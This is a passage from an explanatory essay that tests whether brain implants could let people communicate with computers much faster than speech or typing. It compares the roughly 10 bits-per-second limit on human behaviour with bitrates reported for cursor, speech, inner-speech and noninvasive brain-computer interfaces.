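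The model also predicted that a four-to-one split would be harder than a two-to-one split, but participants found it easier. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single arrow pointing the other way may stand out. They expect a similar capacity for other kinds of thinking but acknowledge that their result doesn't establish this. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows people failing at a task that required little of their eyes or fingers.

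### From a billion bits per second to ten

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as people express in their behaviour. They base the input figure on the six million cones in one eye, the cells that handle most daytime vision. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it can take about 100 distinguishable values. It can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives about 20 × log₂(100²), or roughly 270 bits per second for each cone and 1.6 billion for all six million. They round this to a billion and divide it by the 10 bits per second from their survey of behaviour to get the ratio.

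The ratio depends on where in the eye they measure. The retina compresses the image before sending it down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre fires 50 times a second and each pulse carries 2 bits, the nerve can transmit at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers obtained by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. That estimate gives a ratio of one million. The cone and nerve calculations also describe the most these cells could carry under strong, fast-changing light, whereas the 10 bits per second describe what people actually did.

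Even a ratio of one million shows only that people discard nearly everything their eyes pick up, not whether thought or the body limits how fast they handle the rest. A typist copying a manuscript sees the grain of the paper, the colour of the ink and the desk around the page, and she has to leave all of it out. The ratio would be the same whether she had nothing more to say or had a thousand times more to say but slow fingers.

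Besides the ratio, Zheng and Meister offer an argument about why people feel that they have more to express. People see sharply only within a few degrees of the point where they are looking. A reader who stares at one letter on this line can identify only a few letters on either side. Yet most people believe that they see a sharp, colourful scene all around them, because a glance in any direction brings up the detail. Zheng and Meister suggest that people likewise feel able to have about a thousand thoughts at once because they could have any one of them in the next second, and they call this "the Musk illusion". The evidence for the visual illusion is strong. Extending it to thought is a reasonable guess, but they don't test it.

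### The prediction about Neuralink

Zheng and Meister therefore predict that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he would communicate with it at about 10 bits per second. He could use a telephone instead, without surgery, because engineers designed it to carry speech. Meister repeated the prediction in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, where the neuroscientist Anthony Zador went further and said that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this speed limit.

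The telephone comparison assumes a user who can speak. For someone who can't, even an implant slower than a telephone may be very valuable. For healthy people, the argument is a prediction from existing behaviour, and its weakest point is that nobody knows what causes the limit. Zheng and Meister describe a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons that makes simple visual decisions much as monkeys do, and an image-recognition network whose 650,000 units would correspond to a few square millimetres of cortex. By that standard, the brain has room for many such circuits working side by side, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation for why it doesn't use them that way. Without one, Zador can't be sure that the limit will hold under untested conditions.

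The implant company Paradromics objects in *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* that the prediction holds only if 10 bits per second captures everything that matters. Paradromics has a commercial reason to say so, but Sauerbrei's objection about unconscious movement gives it some support. An implant could perhaps use the signals that control movement to work many joints of a robotic body at once. This would help a person move, but it wouldn't give them more to tell an AI.

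### Could there be a faster inner stream?

A better objection is that every measurement so far has relied on the body. Jiang, who is sceptical of large gains from implants, concedes that existing estimates come from people using natural bodies, natural means of expression and fixed tasks. Plans or meanings could still form faster than anyone can express them. The cube solver's similar inspection and turning speeds don't rule this out, since people who have always used human hands may have learned to think at the speed of their hands.

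Reading and recognition are the best evidence that some mental processes run faster than expression. Ordinary readers take in about 20 bits per second, and the highest estimates for reading and recognising objects reach 45 to 50. These figures rule out a universal limit of exactly 10 bits per second. But a reader only has to follow choices the writer has made, just as the audiobook narrator only has to pronounce them. Even if people could compose as fast as they can recognise, they would produce about 50 bits per second, which is half of Musk's first target for implants and a twentieth of his second.

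Inner speech has no audience to slow it down, but it may be no faster than speaking aloud. In 1962 the psychologist Thomas Landauer had people run through familiar sequences such as the alphabet, both aloud and silently, and found that the two took about the same time. This suggests that fully worded inner speech isn't limited by how fast the tongue can move. We can infer little from this about how much information inner speech conveys, because someone reciting the alphabet isn't choosing what to say.

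In 1990 R. J. Korba estimated a very different rate for inner speech, equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute. He had people solve verbal problems silently, report the abbreviated inner speech they had used, and then expand it into full sentences. The rate is the number of words in the expanded versions divided by the time people had taken to solve the problems. At roughly 4 bits per word, the figure for conversation, that would be about 270 bits per second, the sort of rate Musk hopes for.

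The calculation counts words that people hadn't yet chosen. Someone who thinks "milk" on the way home might later expand it to "I should stop at the shop, because we finished the milk this morning". That sentence has 13 words, but the person may have made only one choice at the time, to run the errand. A listener who knew about the empty carton would learn no more from the sentence than from "milk". Korba's result does suggest that people think in a compressed form, and an AI with detailed information about its user could make good use of such fragments, but the user could also say them aloud.

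The speed of inner speech is an imperfect measure of the speed of thought because much thinking doesn't use words. Xie and Alanwar review studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people believe. Adults who report having little inner speech do worse than others at remembering words and judging rhymes, but equally well on other tasks. These findings weaken any estimate of the speed of thought that relies only on speech and typing. However, they don't provide a faster rate, and the cube and card-deck tasks, whose material isn't verbal, give rates similar to that of speech.

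Images are the strongest case for premise 2. People can recognise a face that they can't describe, and trying to describe it can make them worse at recognising it. Xie and Alanwar cite a replication across many laboratories in which participants watched a video and some then described a face from it. Those who described the face 20 minutes after the video were 16 percentage points less likely to pick the right person from a line-up than those who hadn't described it. For those who described it immediately, the difference was only 4 points. A witness evidently remembers something about a face that words don't convey well. If an implant could read it, the witness might save minutes of talking and get a better likeness.

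The same is true of anything a person has built up slowly and then has to express slowly. Zheng and Meister mention Stephen Wiltshire, an artist who draws cities from memory after seeing them from a helicopter. They imagine that after a 45-minute flight he correctly remembers 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles. That is about 10,000 bits, acquired at only 4 bits per second, which they take as support for their limit. But once the 10,000 bits are in his memory, he still has to draw the buildings one by one. A device that could copy the whole scene from his memory in ten seconds would deliver 1,000 bits per second.

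Such a device would need his brain to hold a complete scene that it could copy. He may instead reconstruct each building as he turns his attention to it, and then the device could go no faster than he does. The results described here don't show which is right. If there is a complete scene to copy, the gain would come in bursts, after long periods of looking or thinking, and his average over the flight and the copying together would still be about 4 bits per second.

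### Why the gains might flatten

Jiang argues against very fast implants by generalising from the cube solver, who chooses which face to turn and leaves the rest to practised routines. If complex behaviour generally comes from a few slow decisions like these, a device that bypassed the muscles would have only those decisions to transmit.

Better implants should therefore help a lot at first, then less and less. Suppose someone needs one second to decide on a 10-bit message and two more to type it. They communicate at 3.3 bits per second. An implant that cuts the two seconds to 0.2 raises the rate to 8.3, but another tenfold improvement raises it only to 9.8. A perfect implant would reach 10. To reach 100 bits per second, the user would have to decide on each message in a tenth of a second. Planning one message while sending another would help a slow typist, but the maximum would still be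 10 bits per second.

Jiang expects another drawback at high speeds, because the more unsent words and actions a decoder picks up, the more the person has to confirm or reject. More electrodes would still help, because the brain's signals are noisy and spread out, and an engineer may need to record an enormous amount of data to recover even a few bits per second reliably.

Jiang's article presents no new data, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Researchers have measured low rates in many tasks, and they generally agree that practised movements don't require a separate decision for each muscle. The claim that goals can't form much faster once the body is bypassed is a conjecture, and so is the shape of the curve.

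Jiang also offers an evolutionary reason to expect a limit. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles, whose basic proteins are much the same in all mammals, may set the tempo that brains have to match. On this view, intentions that formed orders of magnitude faster would need a kind of timing that brains never evolved. This explanation for the similar rhythms is speculative, and even at a fixed tempo, the amount of information conveyed at each step could vary. Someone who chose among 1,000 options at each step instead of 10 would convey three times as much information at the same pace.

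### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this directly by measuring one person's best performance by hand, by voice and by implant on the same task. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* shows the basic design. Its participants did the same pointing tasks with both devices, and reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with the mouse but only 0.3 to 0.5 with the BCI. Because the same people used both devices, a gap that large reflects the device. To learn about thought, researchers would need an implant good enough that its errors no longer limit the user's speed.

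Researchers could check whether the implant is limiting the user's speed by having the user run through well-rehearsed sequences of intended letters or movements as fast as possible. If the implant keeps up with those but messages the user makes up arrive more slowly, the delay lies in making them up. The communication task itself should have two versions, one in which the user copies material and one in which the user decides what to say. Hands, voice and implant should all have the same predictive software, since otherwise the implant could get credit for words that a language model guessed. Only messages the user confirms should count. Users would also need months of practice with the implant, because they have had decades with their hands and voices.

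If the body is the bottleneck, the implant should be faster than speech in both versions, and the gap should grow as engineers improve the implant. If thought is the bottleneck, the implant might be faster for copying, but its speed for original messages should level off near the rate of speech. A third version, in which people convey a remembered face or scene, would test whether images are an exception.

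Finding participants would be difficult. Most people with implants are paralysed, so researchers can't measure what their hands could do, and surgeons have little justification for implanting healthy volunteers. Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for a week or two before surgery and can still type and speak normally. But doctors place those electrodes to find seizures, and two weeks is too short for the practice the test requires. If a user did complete the test, producing original messages at 30 bits per second would be enough to show that their voice had limited their speed. For Musk's forecast to be right, the rate would have to be at least 100 bits per second.

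## How fast can implants read what a person intends?

The third premise of the bandwidth argument is that an implant can carry far more information than hands and voices do, both out of the brain and into it. People with paralysis now use implants to move cursors and to speak, so the claim about output can be checked. The best cursor users perform about as well as people using a mouse. The fastest speech implant produces about 75 words a minute, less than half the pace of ordinary conversation.

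### From electrode to text

An electrode in the cortex picks up a voltage that varies with the activity of the cells around it. Software filters out the slow changes and detects spikes, the brief pulses of nearby neurons. It counts the spikes at each electrode in windows of about 10 or 20 milliseconds, usually without identifying which neuron produced each one. Often it also measures the strength of the fastest voltage fluctuations. Engineers call these numbers features. With 256 electrodes and two features for each, the decoder receives 512 numbers at every step.

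To move a cursor, the decoder has to turn these numbers into a velocity. Many neurons in motor cortex fire faster for some directions of movement than for others. Suppose one fires 30 times a second when the user intends to go right and 10 times a second for left. In a fiftieth of a second it will usually fire once or not at all, so its count alone is nearly useless. The combined counts of a hundred such neurons with different preferred directions are much more informative.

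*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind, with arrays of 96 electrodes in the part of motor cortex that controls the hand. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object with noisy instruments, estimated the cursor's velocity by combining the latest brain signals with the cursor's recent movement. A second algorithm estimated whether the user was trying to click. To calibrate the decoder, two participants watched a cursor move by itself and attempted to move along with it, which gave the software examples of brain activity paired with a known intention. Newer decoders often use neural networks instead of a Kalman filter, but they still need examples to learn from.

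A speech decoder records from the brain region that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx while the user tries to speak, even if no intelligible sound comes out. Many times a second, a neural network estimates the probability of each of English's roughly 40 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. A language model then searches for the sequence of words that best fits both these probabilities and ordinary usage.

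The language model's expectations, called the language-model prior, can outweigh the brain signal. For example, the lips move in nearly the same way for "p" and "b", so the network might give odds of 60 to 40 that the user tried to say "pat" and not "bat". If the sentence so far is "he hit the ball with his", the language model might rate "bat" 50 times as likely as "pat". The decoder multiplies the two, getting 60 × 1 = 60 for "pat" and 40 × 50 = 2,000 for "bat", so it prints "bat" with 97 per cent confidence.

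Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, replace this chain with a single network that turns brain activity into whole sentences, which lets engineers train all the stages together. The network has no separate phoneme stage where researchers could see what came from the brain before the language model changed it, so the person's own output is harder to measure.

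### Two ways to score a device

Typing speed is a poor measure of a decoder because it also depends on the keyboard. One of Pandarinath's participants, a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement), typed 24 correct characters a minute on a standard layout and 32 with the same implant on a layout that puts common letters close together. The researchers therefore also used a grid of 36 squares. The computer lit up a random square, the user selected it, and the computer lit up another.

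They scored this task with the achieved bitrate:

achieved bitrate = log₂(N − 1) × max(correct − wrong, 0) / time

N is the number of options. The formula subtracts wrong selections from right ones because a person typing must select the delete key to undo each mistake. It uses N − 1 because one option must be the delete key. If a user gets 32 squares right and 2 wrong in 60 seconds, the net number is 30, and each counts for log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits. The achieved bitrate is therefore 5.13 × 30 / 60, or 2.6 bits per second.

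Many older studies, and most studies of scalp recording, use the information transfer rate that the neurologist Jonathan Wolpaw introduced to the field. If P is the proportion of selections that are right, each selection counts for

log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

bits. For the same user, P is 32/34, which gives 4.55 bits per selection. Thirty-four selections in a minute again make 2.6 bits per second.

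The two scores diverge when the user makes many mistakes. If 17 of the 34 selections are wrong, the achieved bitrate is zero, but Wolpaw's formula still gives 0.9 bits per second. In theory, those selections contain some information, because the user selects the right square far more often than any other single square and could get a message through by repeating it enough times. In practice, the delete key would also fail half the time, so the user would make no progress on a sentence.

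*Information Transfer Rate in BCIs* (Arslan and Sinha, 2023) describes other weaknesses in Wolpaw's formula. The formula assumes that the user wants every option equally often, that errors fall evenly on all the wrong options, and that each selection is independent of the others. None of this is true of spelling. People need "e" more often than "z", and a decoder tends to confuse options with similar signals.

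The achieved bitrate is also calculated as if all options were equally likely. That is correct for the grid, where a computer picks squares at random, but it would greatly overstate how much information the same selections convey in English. Pandarinath's best participant, a 63-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, scored 3.7 bits per second on the grid. When he copied sentences, he typed 39 characters a minute, or about 0.7 bits per second at 1 bit per character. He controlled the cursor equally well in both tasks, but it takes about 5 bits to identify a random square and only about 1 to identify an English letter in context.

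### Cursor control

*What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?* (Baranauskas, 2014) compared experiments in which a subject used an implant to steer a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target. Most achieved less than 3 bits per second, against about 10 for a person tapping targets by hand. Apart from two exceptions, the rate had hardly risen in ten years. Baranauskas argued that progress was limited by how little researchers knew about what neurons in motor cortex encode, rather than by electronics or computing power.

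Pandarinath and colleagues improved on earlier human results mainly through better decoding. Their three participants averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second on the grid. Two of them had scored 0.64 and 0.93 bits per second in a previous study. In that study they typed freely, which also requires thinking of words, but the researchers judged this too small a factor to explain the gain.

They based that judgement on the woman with ALS, who typed 32 characters a minute when copying sentences and 24 when answering questions in her own words. This resembles the test of premise 2 that compares copied with original messages, and it suggests that at such low speeds the implant limits the user much more than thinking does. The comparison is rough because the researchers asked her to keep her hands still while she composed her answers but let her move them while she copied.

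Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, roughly doubled the best of these scores. According to Neuralink (2024), his daily peak rose from about 4 bits per second to 8 within days of starting. It then dropped to 2 after some of the electrode threads pulled out of his brain. Engineers made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, changed how it turned signals into movement, and improved the user interface. His peak returned to around 8, with fewer working electrodes than at the start.

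Hahn and colleagues (2025) found a similarly loose connection between the number of electrodes and performance in 14 arrays from the long-running BrainGate trials. They scored each array by how clearly the intended movement stood out from the noise in the decoder's output. The score rose with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 200 electrodes to 400 improves it only as much as going from 100 to 200. Interface capacity, by contrast, doubles when the number of electrodes doubles. Three of the arrays peaked above 4.5, compared with 6.3 for able-bodied people using a mouse.

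By January 2026, Neuralink claimed that people with its implant could match the speed of a hand-operated mouse. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the company's benchmark for able-bodied mouse users is 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants had exceeded this range, and one had passed 10 bits per second within his first week.

Neuralink said in a blog post on October 1, 2026, that it had used more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants to train networks that turn noisy, drifting spikes into more stable signals for a decoder (summarised in The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*). The training was self-supervised, so the networks learned recurring patterns in brain activity without anyone labelling what the user had been trying to do. In a post the next day, reproduced by ETV Bharat (2026), the company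 announced a record of 11.32 bits per second and said that this exceeded "the performance of most able-bodied people".

The new record belongs to a participant known as P15, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). Six participants set personal records, and three of them beat Neuralink's previous best of 10.39. Neuralink compared one practised user's best performance with the usual range for people using a mouse. It measured both itself, and ETV Bharat notes that nobody had independently checked the comparison. Chip.pl also warns against comparing the figure with results from other laboratories, which use different tasks and formulas.

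A fairer test would give able-bodied people the same grid, the same amount of practice and the same number of attempts at a record. Practised people reached 10 to 12 bits per second in Fitts's 1954 experiments, though he calculated the rate with a different formula. P15 is probably about as fast as a practised person using their hand, which is remarkable for someone who can't use their hands, but this doesn't show that implants are faster than hands.

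The new networks improved reliability more than speed. The speed record rose by 9 per cent. Participants had been spending an average of 55 minutes a week on calibration, and some went from a ten-minute session every day to one every week. Some decoders kept working for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier was still usable.

The networks behind these results were tailored to individual participants, rather than being one large model trained on all 50,000 hours. Models that pooled several people's recordings hadn't yet improved live control. In one encouraging case, Neuralink moved a model from one participant to another with 99 per cent of its internal settings fixed, and the model still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. Academic researchers have reported more benefit from pooling. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor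 Decoder* (2025) describes a network trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people, which improved decoding on eight tasks.

Even the record is slow for communicating with a computer in words. On a grid of 36 squares, 11.32 bits per second would mean 2.2 correct selections a second. If the squares were letters, P15 would type about 26 words a minute, or 2.2 bits per second of English, which is little more than half the average typist's rate. Live in the Future reports that a participant in the BrainGate2 trial typed 22 words a minute by another method, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. He imagined tapping the keys of an ordinary keyboard, and the decoder identified the finger movements he intended.

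### Speech

Speech implants produce text faster because each attempted word yields several characters. If a word has five characters and each character carries 1 bit, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that decoded 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second, from a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. This was more than three times the previous record for an implant, but the decoder got nearly one in four words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

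A team led by researchers at the University of California, Davis, removed most of these errors a year later. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues describe a man with ALS, Casey Harrell, who received 256 electrodes. On the first day of use, after 30 minutes of training data, the system got 99.6 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 50. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and with 1.4 more hours of data the system got 90.2 per cent right. Its accuracy later rose to 97.5 per cent and stayed there until more than eight months after the surgery.

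Harrell then used the implant at home, mostly without researchers present. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) summarises the results, which the team published in Nature Medicine in June. In nearly two years and more than 3,800 hours of use, he produced over 183,000 sentences and close to 2 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, or 4.7 bits per second. In controlled tests, the implant got over 99 per cent of the words right.

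Everyday accuracy seems to have been somewhat lower. UC Davis Health says that Harrell rated 92 per cent of his sentences accurate or mostly correct. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) says that he rated 79 per cent correct or mostly correct and was able to correct another 13 per cent, which apparently accounts for the 92. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If 99 per cent of words were right and the errors fell at random, about 90 per cent of sentences would have no errors, noticeably more than the 79 per cent he rated correct or mostly correct.

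The average of 56 words a minute also covers only the time when Harrell was speaking. Two million words over 3,800 hours is about 9 words a minute, or 0.7 bits per second. He spent the rest of the time listening, reading, thinking and using the cursor, so even a decoder with no speed limit would have left most of those hours unchanged.

Neuralink has since reported a higher speed. One participant in its speech trial reached 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors in his first week, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). That is about 6.3 bits per second. This is an early result from one person, and El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) points out that the result has no scientific or regulatory certification.

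| What the user attempts | Speed | Bits per second at 1 bit per character | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at letters (2017) | 39 characters a minute | 0.7 | Rate counts correct characters only |
| Typing on an imagined keyboard (2026) | 22 words a minute | 1.8 | 1.6% of words |
| Speaking (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 | About 24% of words |
| Speaking, at home (2026) | 56 words a minute | 4.7 | Under 1% of words in controlled tests |
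| Speaking, company result (2026) | 75 words a minute | 6.3 | 5.8% |

Musk wrote on X on October 30, 2026, that output through the implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", according to El Español. Speech decoders will probably keep improving, and they have plenty of room to do so, since the speakers in Bergey and DeDeo's conversations produced nearly 200 words a minute. But a decoder that reads attempts to speak can't produce words faster than the person attempts them. Sergey Stavisky, one of the leaders of the Davis study, described the system as "keeping up as he attempts to speak faster", which suggests that its speed now depends in large part on how fast Harrell tries to speak. An implant would have to read something other than attempted speech to be much faster than the fastest speakers.

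### Voice without a language model

Text appears only after the decoder has selected the words. Two groups reported in 2025 that they could produce sound almost at the same time as the user tried to speak.

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco worked with a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. They recorded from 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain and converted the signals to sound in 80-millisecond steps. She reached about 48 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and about 91 with a fixed set of 50 phrases. Choosing one of 50 phrases conveys at most 5.6 bits, however long the phrase is. If the phrases averaged five words, she would have conveyed about 1.7 bits per second with them, less than with the larger vocabulary, even though 91 words a minute looks like the fastest speech in the field.

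The Davis team gave Harrell a synthetic voice that followed his attempts to speak within a few hundredths of a second. He could stress a word, turn a statement into a question and sing simple melodies. Words per minute doesn't measure these abilities, so converting his text to bits leaves out some of what he could now express. The voice had no fixed vocabulary, and no language model corrected its output. Listeners understood a little over half of the words, whereas the text decoder got nearly all of them right with signals from the same electrodes. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of synthesising clear sound, but much of it is probably due to the text decoder's language model.

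### Inner speech

In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford tested whether an implant could decode words that users imagined saying without trying to speak. The four participants had electrodes in motor cortex, where imagined speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech but weaker. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder identified imagined sentences in real time and got up to 74 per cent of the words right.

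Kunz and colleagues also looked for words that participants hadn't meant to send. When participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the researchers found traces of number words in the signal, apparently because people counted silently. This supports Jiang's distinction between decodable information and expression, since the participants had chosen to count but not to tell anyone the numbers. The researchers tried two safeguards. In one, they trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. In the other, the decoder output nothing until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

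Imagining words takes less effort than trying to move weakened muscles, so decoding imagined speech could make implants more comfortable to use and may help some users communicate faster. But the decoder was less accurate than with attempted speech, and the sentences in the experiment consisted of fully formed words in sequence. The study didn't find the faster inner stream that premise 2 depends on, though it wasn't designed to look for one.

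### How much of the text comes from the user

A language model can raise a user's words per minute without increasing the amount of information the user conveys. Suppose a friend writes to ask about dinner, and the software offers four replies of 100 characters each. The user picks one in two seconds. This produces text at 600 words a minute, but choosing among four options takes only 2 bits, so the user has conveyed 1 bit per second.

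The prior uses the redundancy that Shannon measured. If the language model assigns the four replies equal probability and one of them is exactly what the user would have written, then 2 bits are enough to specify the message, and spelling out 100 characters would waste the user's time. Information is lost when none of the replies is quite right. A user who wanted to say "yes, but I'd rather not see your brother" may accept "Yes, I'd love to come!" because it is already written. That reply omits the part about the brother, which was the least predictable and carried most of the information.

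Converting speech results at 1 bit per character therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the information in the text, but it may overstate how much of that information came from the user. A decoder that is given the topic of a conversation and the identity of the listener needs less information from the brain to produce the same sentence. Its users may save a lot of effort even if the information they supply per second stays the same or falls.

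In a 72-hour session at the home of a participant with ALS, Neuralink engineers connected the participant's implant to Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI. The participant imagines the words "Hey, Neuralink" and states a task, and Grok then takes over the computer and carries it out. The participant supplies about 25 bits in a five-word request, even if Grok makes hundreds of clicks and keystrokes to fulfil it.

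### Recording without electrodes in the brain

Altman has said he wouldn't have anything sewn to his brain, and many healthy people would presumably agree. Several devices record from further away, but their signal is generally weaker or more blurred.

Electrodes can rest on the surface of the brain, as they did in the Berkeley and San Francisco study. Placing them there still requires opening the skull, but the signal can be very steady. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a man with ALS operated computer programs with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration, at a median accuracy of 90.6 per cent. With six equally likely commands, each command carries at most 2.6 bits.

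The company Synchron makes an implant that can be placed without opening the skull. Surgeons thread a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck and into a large blood vessel next to motor cortex. The electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons through the vessel wall, which is enough to detect a few kinds of intended movement. In the first published results, from 2020, two men with ALS typed about 14 and 20 characters a minute, or 0.2 and 0.3 bits per second for English text. An eye tracker moved the cursor and the implant provided the clicks, so most of the information about which letter they wanted came from their eyes.

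Recording from the scalp requires no surgery, but the signals are faint after passing through the skull. Baranauskas put the speed of typical systems of his time at 0.25 to 0.5 bits per second. He gave the example of a wheelchair moving at half a metre per second. A 1-bit command to stop would take two to four seconds, during which the chair would travel one to two metres.

Systems that use flickering targets do much better. The user looks at one of many squares on a screen, each flickering in its own pattern, and that pattern appears faintly in the signals over the visual cortex. The decoder compares these signals with the squares' patterns and infers which square the user is looking at. Shi, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and approaching maximum information rate of noninvasive visual brain-computer interface*, treated the path from screen to scalp as a noisy communication channel.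 They showed ten people random flicker, measured the signal and noise in the response at each frequency, and estimated a ceiling of 63 bits per second, give or take 20. A more cautious method gave 25.

They also reported a record of 50 bits per second. Their best participant looked at one of 40 targets, and the decoder identified it in a tenth of a second with 97 per cent accuracy. By Wolpaw's formula, each selection conveys 4.97 bits, and dividing by 0.1 seconds gives about 50 bits per second. The calculation leaves out the time people need to find the next target and move their eyes to it. Adding the one second that the researchers allowed for this in free spelling lowers the rate to 4.5 bits per second.

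Eight people tried the system for real spelling. They averaged 6.1 bits per second when the screen showed them where to look next, and 3.7 bits per second when they typed a phrase without such cues. Both scores treat the 40 targets as equally likely. Most participants needed about 1.3 seconds per character, which is 0.8 bits per second of English. The ceiling of 63 bits per second is a measure of how well flicker travels from a screen through the brain to the scalp. The screen generates nearly all of that signal, and the user contributes only the choice of where to look, which an eye-tracking camera can also detect.

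Other devices worn on the head record signals from outside the brain. The Brainfingers headband tested in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* relies heavily on muscle and eye signals. Its users clicked by tensing the jaw and moved the pointer up and down by tensing or relaxing the forehead. Its rate of less than half a bit per second is therefore weak evidence about how fast brain signals can convey information.

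Meta has tried to decode what people type using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the tiny magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head. For its Brain2Qwerty v2 system, nine volunteers each typed for ten hours in a MEG machine, which gave about 22,000 sentences for training. A language model fills in text that the noisy recordings leave uncertain. The system recovers text that the volunteers were physically typing. MEG machines also usually need a room shielded from outside magnetic fields.

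Merge Labs, which OpenAI and Altman back, wants to record from deep in the brain without placing electrodes there. It plans to use molecules to make contact with neurons and ultrasound to carry information in and out. The company launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million. Its founders include Altman and Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer who works on imaging cells with ultrasound.

Ultrasound can already show brain activity indirectly, because active neurons draw more blood and moving blood changes the echoes. In 2023, Caltech researchers used this to tell which of eight directions a monkey was planning to move in, which conveys at most 3 bits. In 2024, another team that included Shapiro imaged a man's brain while he played a video game and a guitar, using a window that surgeons had fitted in his skull after an injury. But the blood response takes a second or more to build up,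 so a decoder that depends on it will have trouble following speech at about three words a second.

The molecular part of the plan is meant to avoid this delay. Shapiro's laboratory has worked with gas vesicles, tiny air-filled protein shells that some microbes make and that strongly reflect ultrasound. If neurons made a version whose echo changed whenever the cell fired, ultrasound might detect the firing directly, but getting human neurons to make it would require gene therapy. At its launch, Merge Labs presented this as a long-term research programme and gave no communication speed for any user, so the work does not yet add evidence for premise 3.

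### The 200 bits per second from sheep

Paradromics reports the highest data rate of any brain implant company, saying that its Connexus implant has exceeded 200 bits per second in sheep. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep, recorded their brain activity, and used a decoder to identify the tones. In a demonstration, they assigned a letter to every five tones, so that text scrolls at the pace of a skilled reader. Alongside it, the company shows text at speeds it considers representative of the Neuralink and Synchron devices.

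This test of interface capacity is well designed because the researchers know exactly which tones they played, so they can calculate how much of that information passes through the electrodes and the decoder. An implant that scored 5 bits per second on this test would be poorly suited to reading fast speech.

But the sheep only heard text that the researchers had written. An animal's auditory cortex responds to sounds even when the animal isn't paying attention, so the score can rise without anyone choosing anything faster. The Neuralink rate in the comparison comes from people who had to notice a target and move a cursor to it. A person listening to the same tones as the sheep might produce 200 bits per second of decodable signal and still need several seconds to write a short reply.

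Paradromics announced in October 2026 that recordings from two sheep had remained stable for more than four years, and that it was moving on to its first study in people. Matt Angle, its chief executive, said the platform had shown "the highest information transfer rates of any BCI". The human study could allow a direct comparison with the other results if participants choose their own messages and the company counts only what they meant to send.

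## What can an implant put into the brain?

The third premise also includes the claim that an implant could carry far more information into the brain than the senses do. But healthy people hardly lack input. Their eyes already pick up at least a million times as much information as they express in behaviour. Musk himself complains mainly that output is slow.

The senses take in more than a person uses, and this surplus lets people choose what to attend to. A driver uses very little of the scene at any moment but can't know in advance which part will matter. People who lose a sense lose that choice, and an implant could give some of it back. To benefit a healthy person, who already has that choice, an implant would have to offer something that eyes and ears can't, such as a sense of infrared light or a skill that needs no practice.

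### From a pulse of current to a spot of light

The current from a stimulating electrode makes nearby neurons fire by shifting the voltage across their membranes. If the electrode is in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, the person usually sees a small spot of light called a phosphene. This region maps the visual field, so the electrode's position determines where the spot appears.

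Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, argue that it is misleading to expect a thousand electrodes to produce a picture made of a thousand dots, like a stadium scoreboard. They built a computer model of the visual cortex in which each cell has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field that it responds to. To predict what a person will see, the model adds up the receptive fields of all the cells that the current reaches, giving more weight to those it drives harder. Its predictions correlated at about 0.8 with the currents that people in earlier experiments had needed to see a phosphene, and nearly as well with how bright they said it was.

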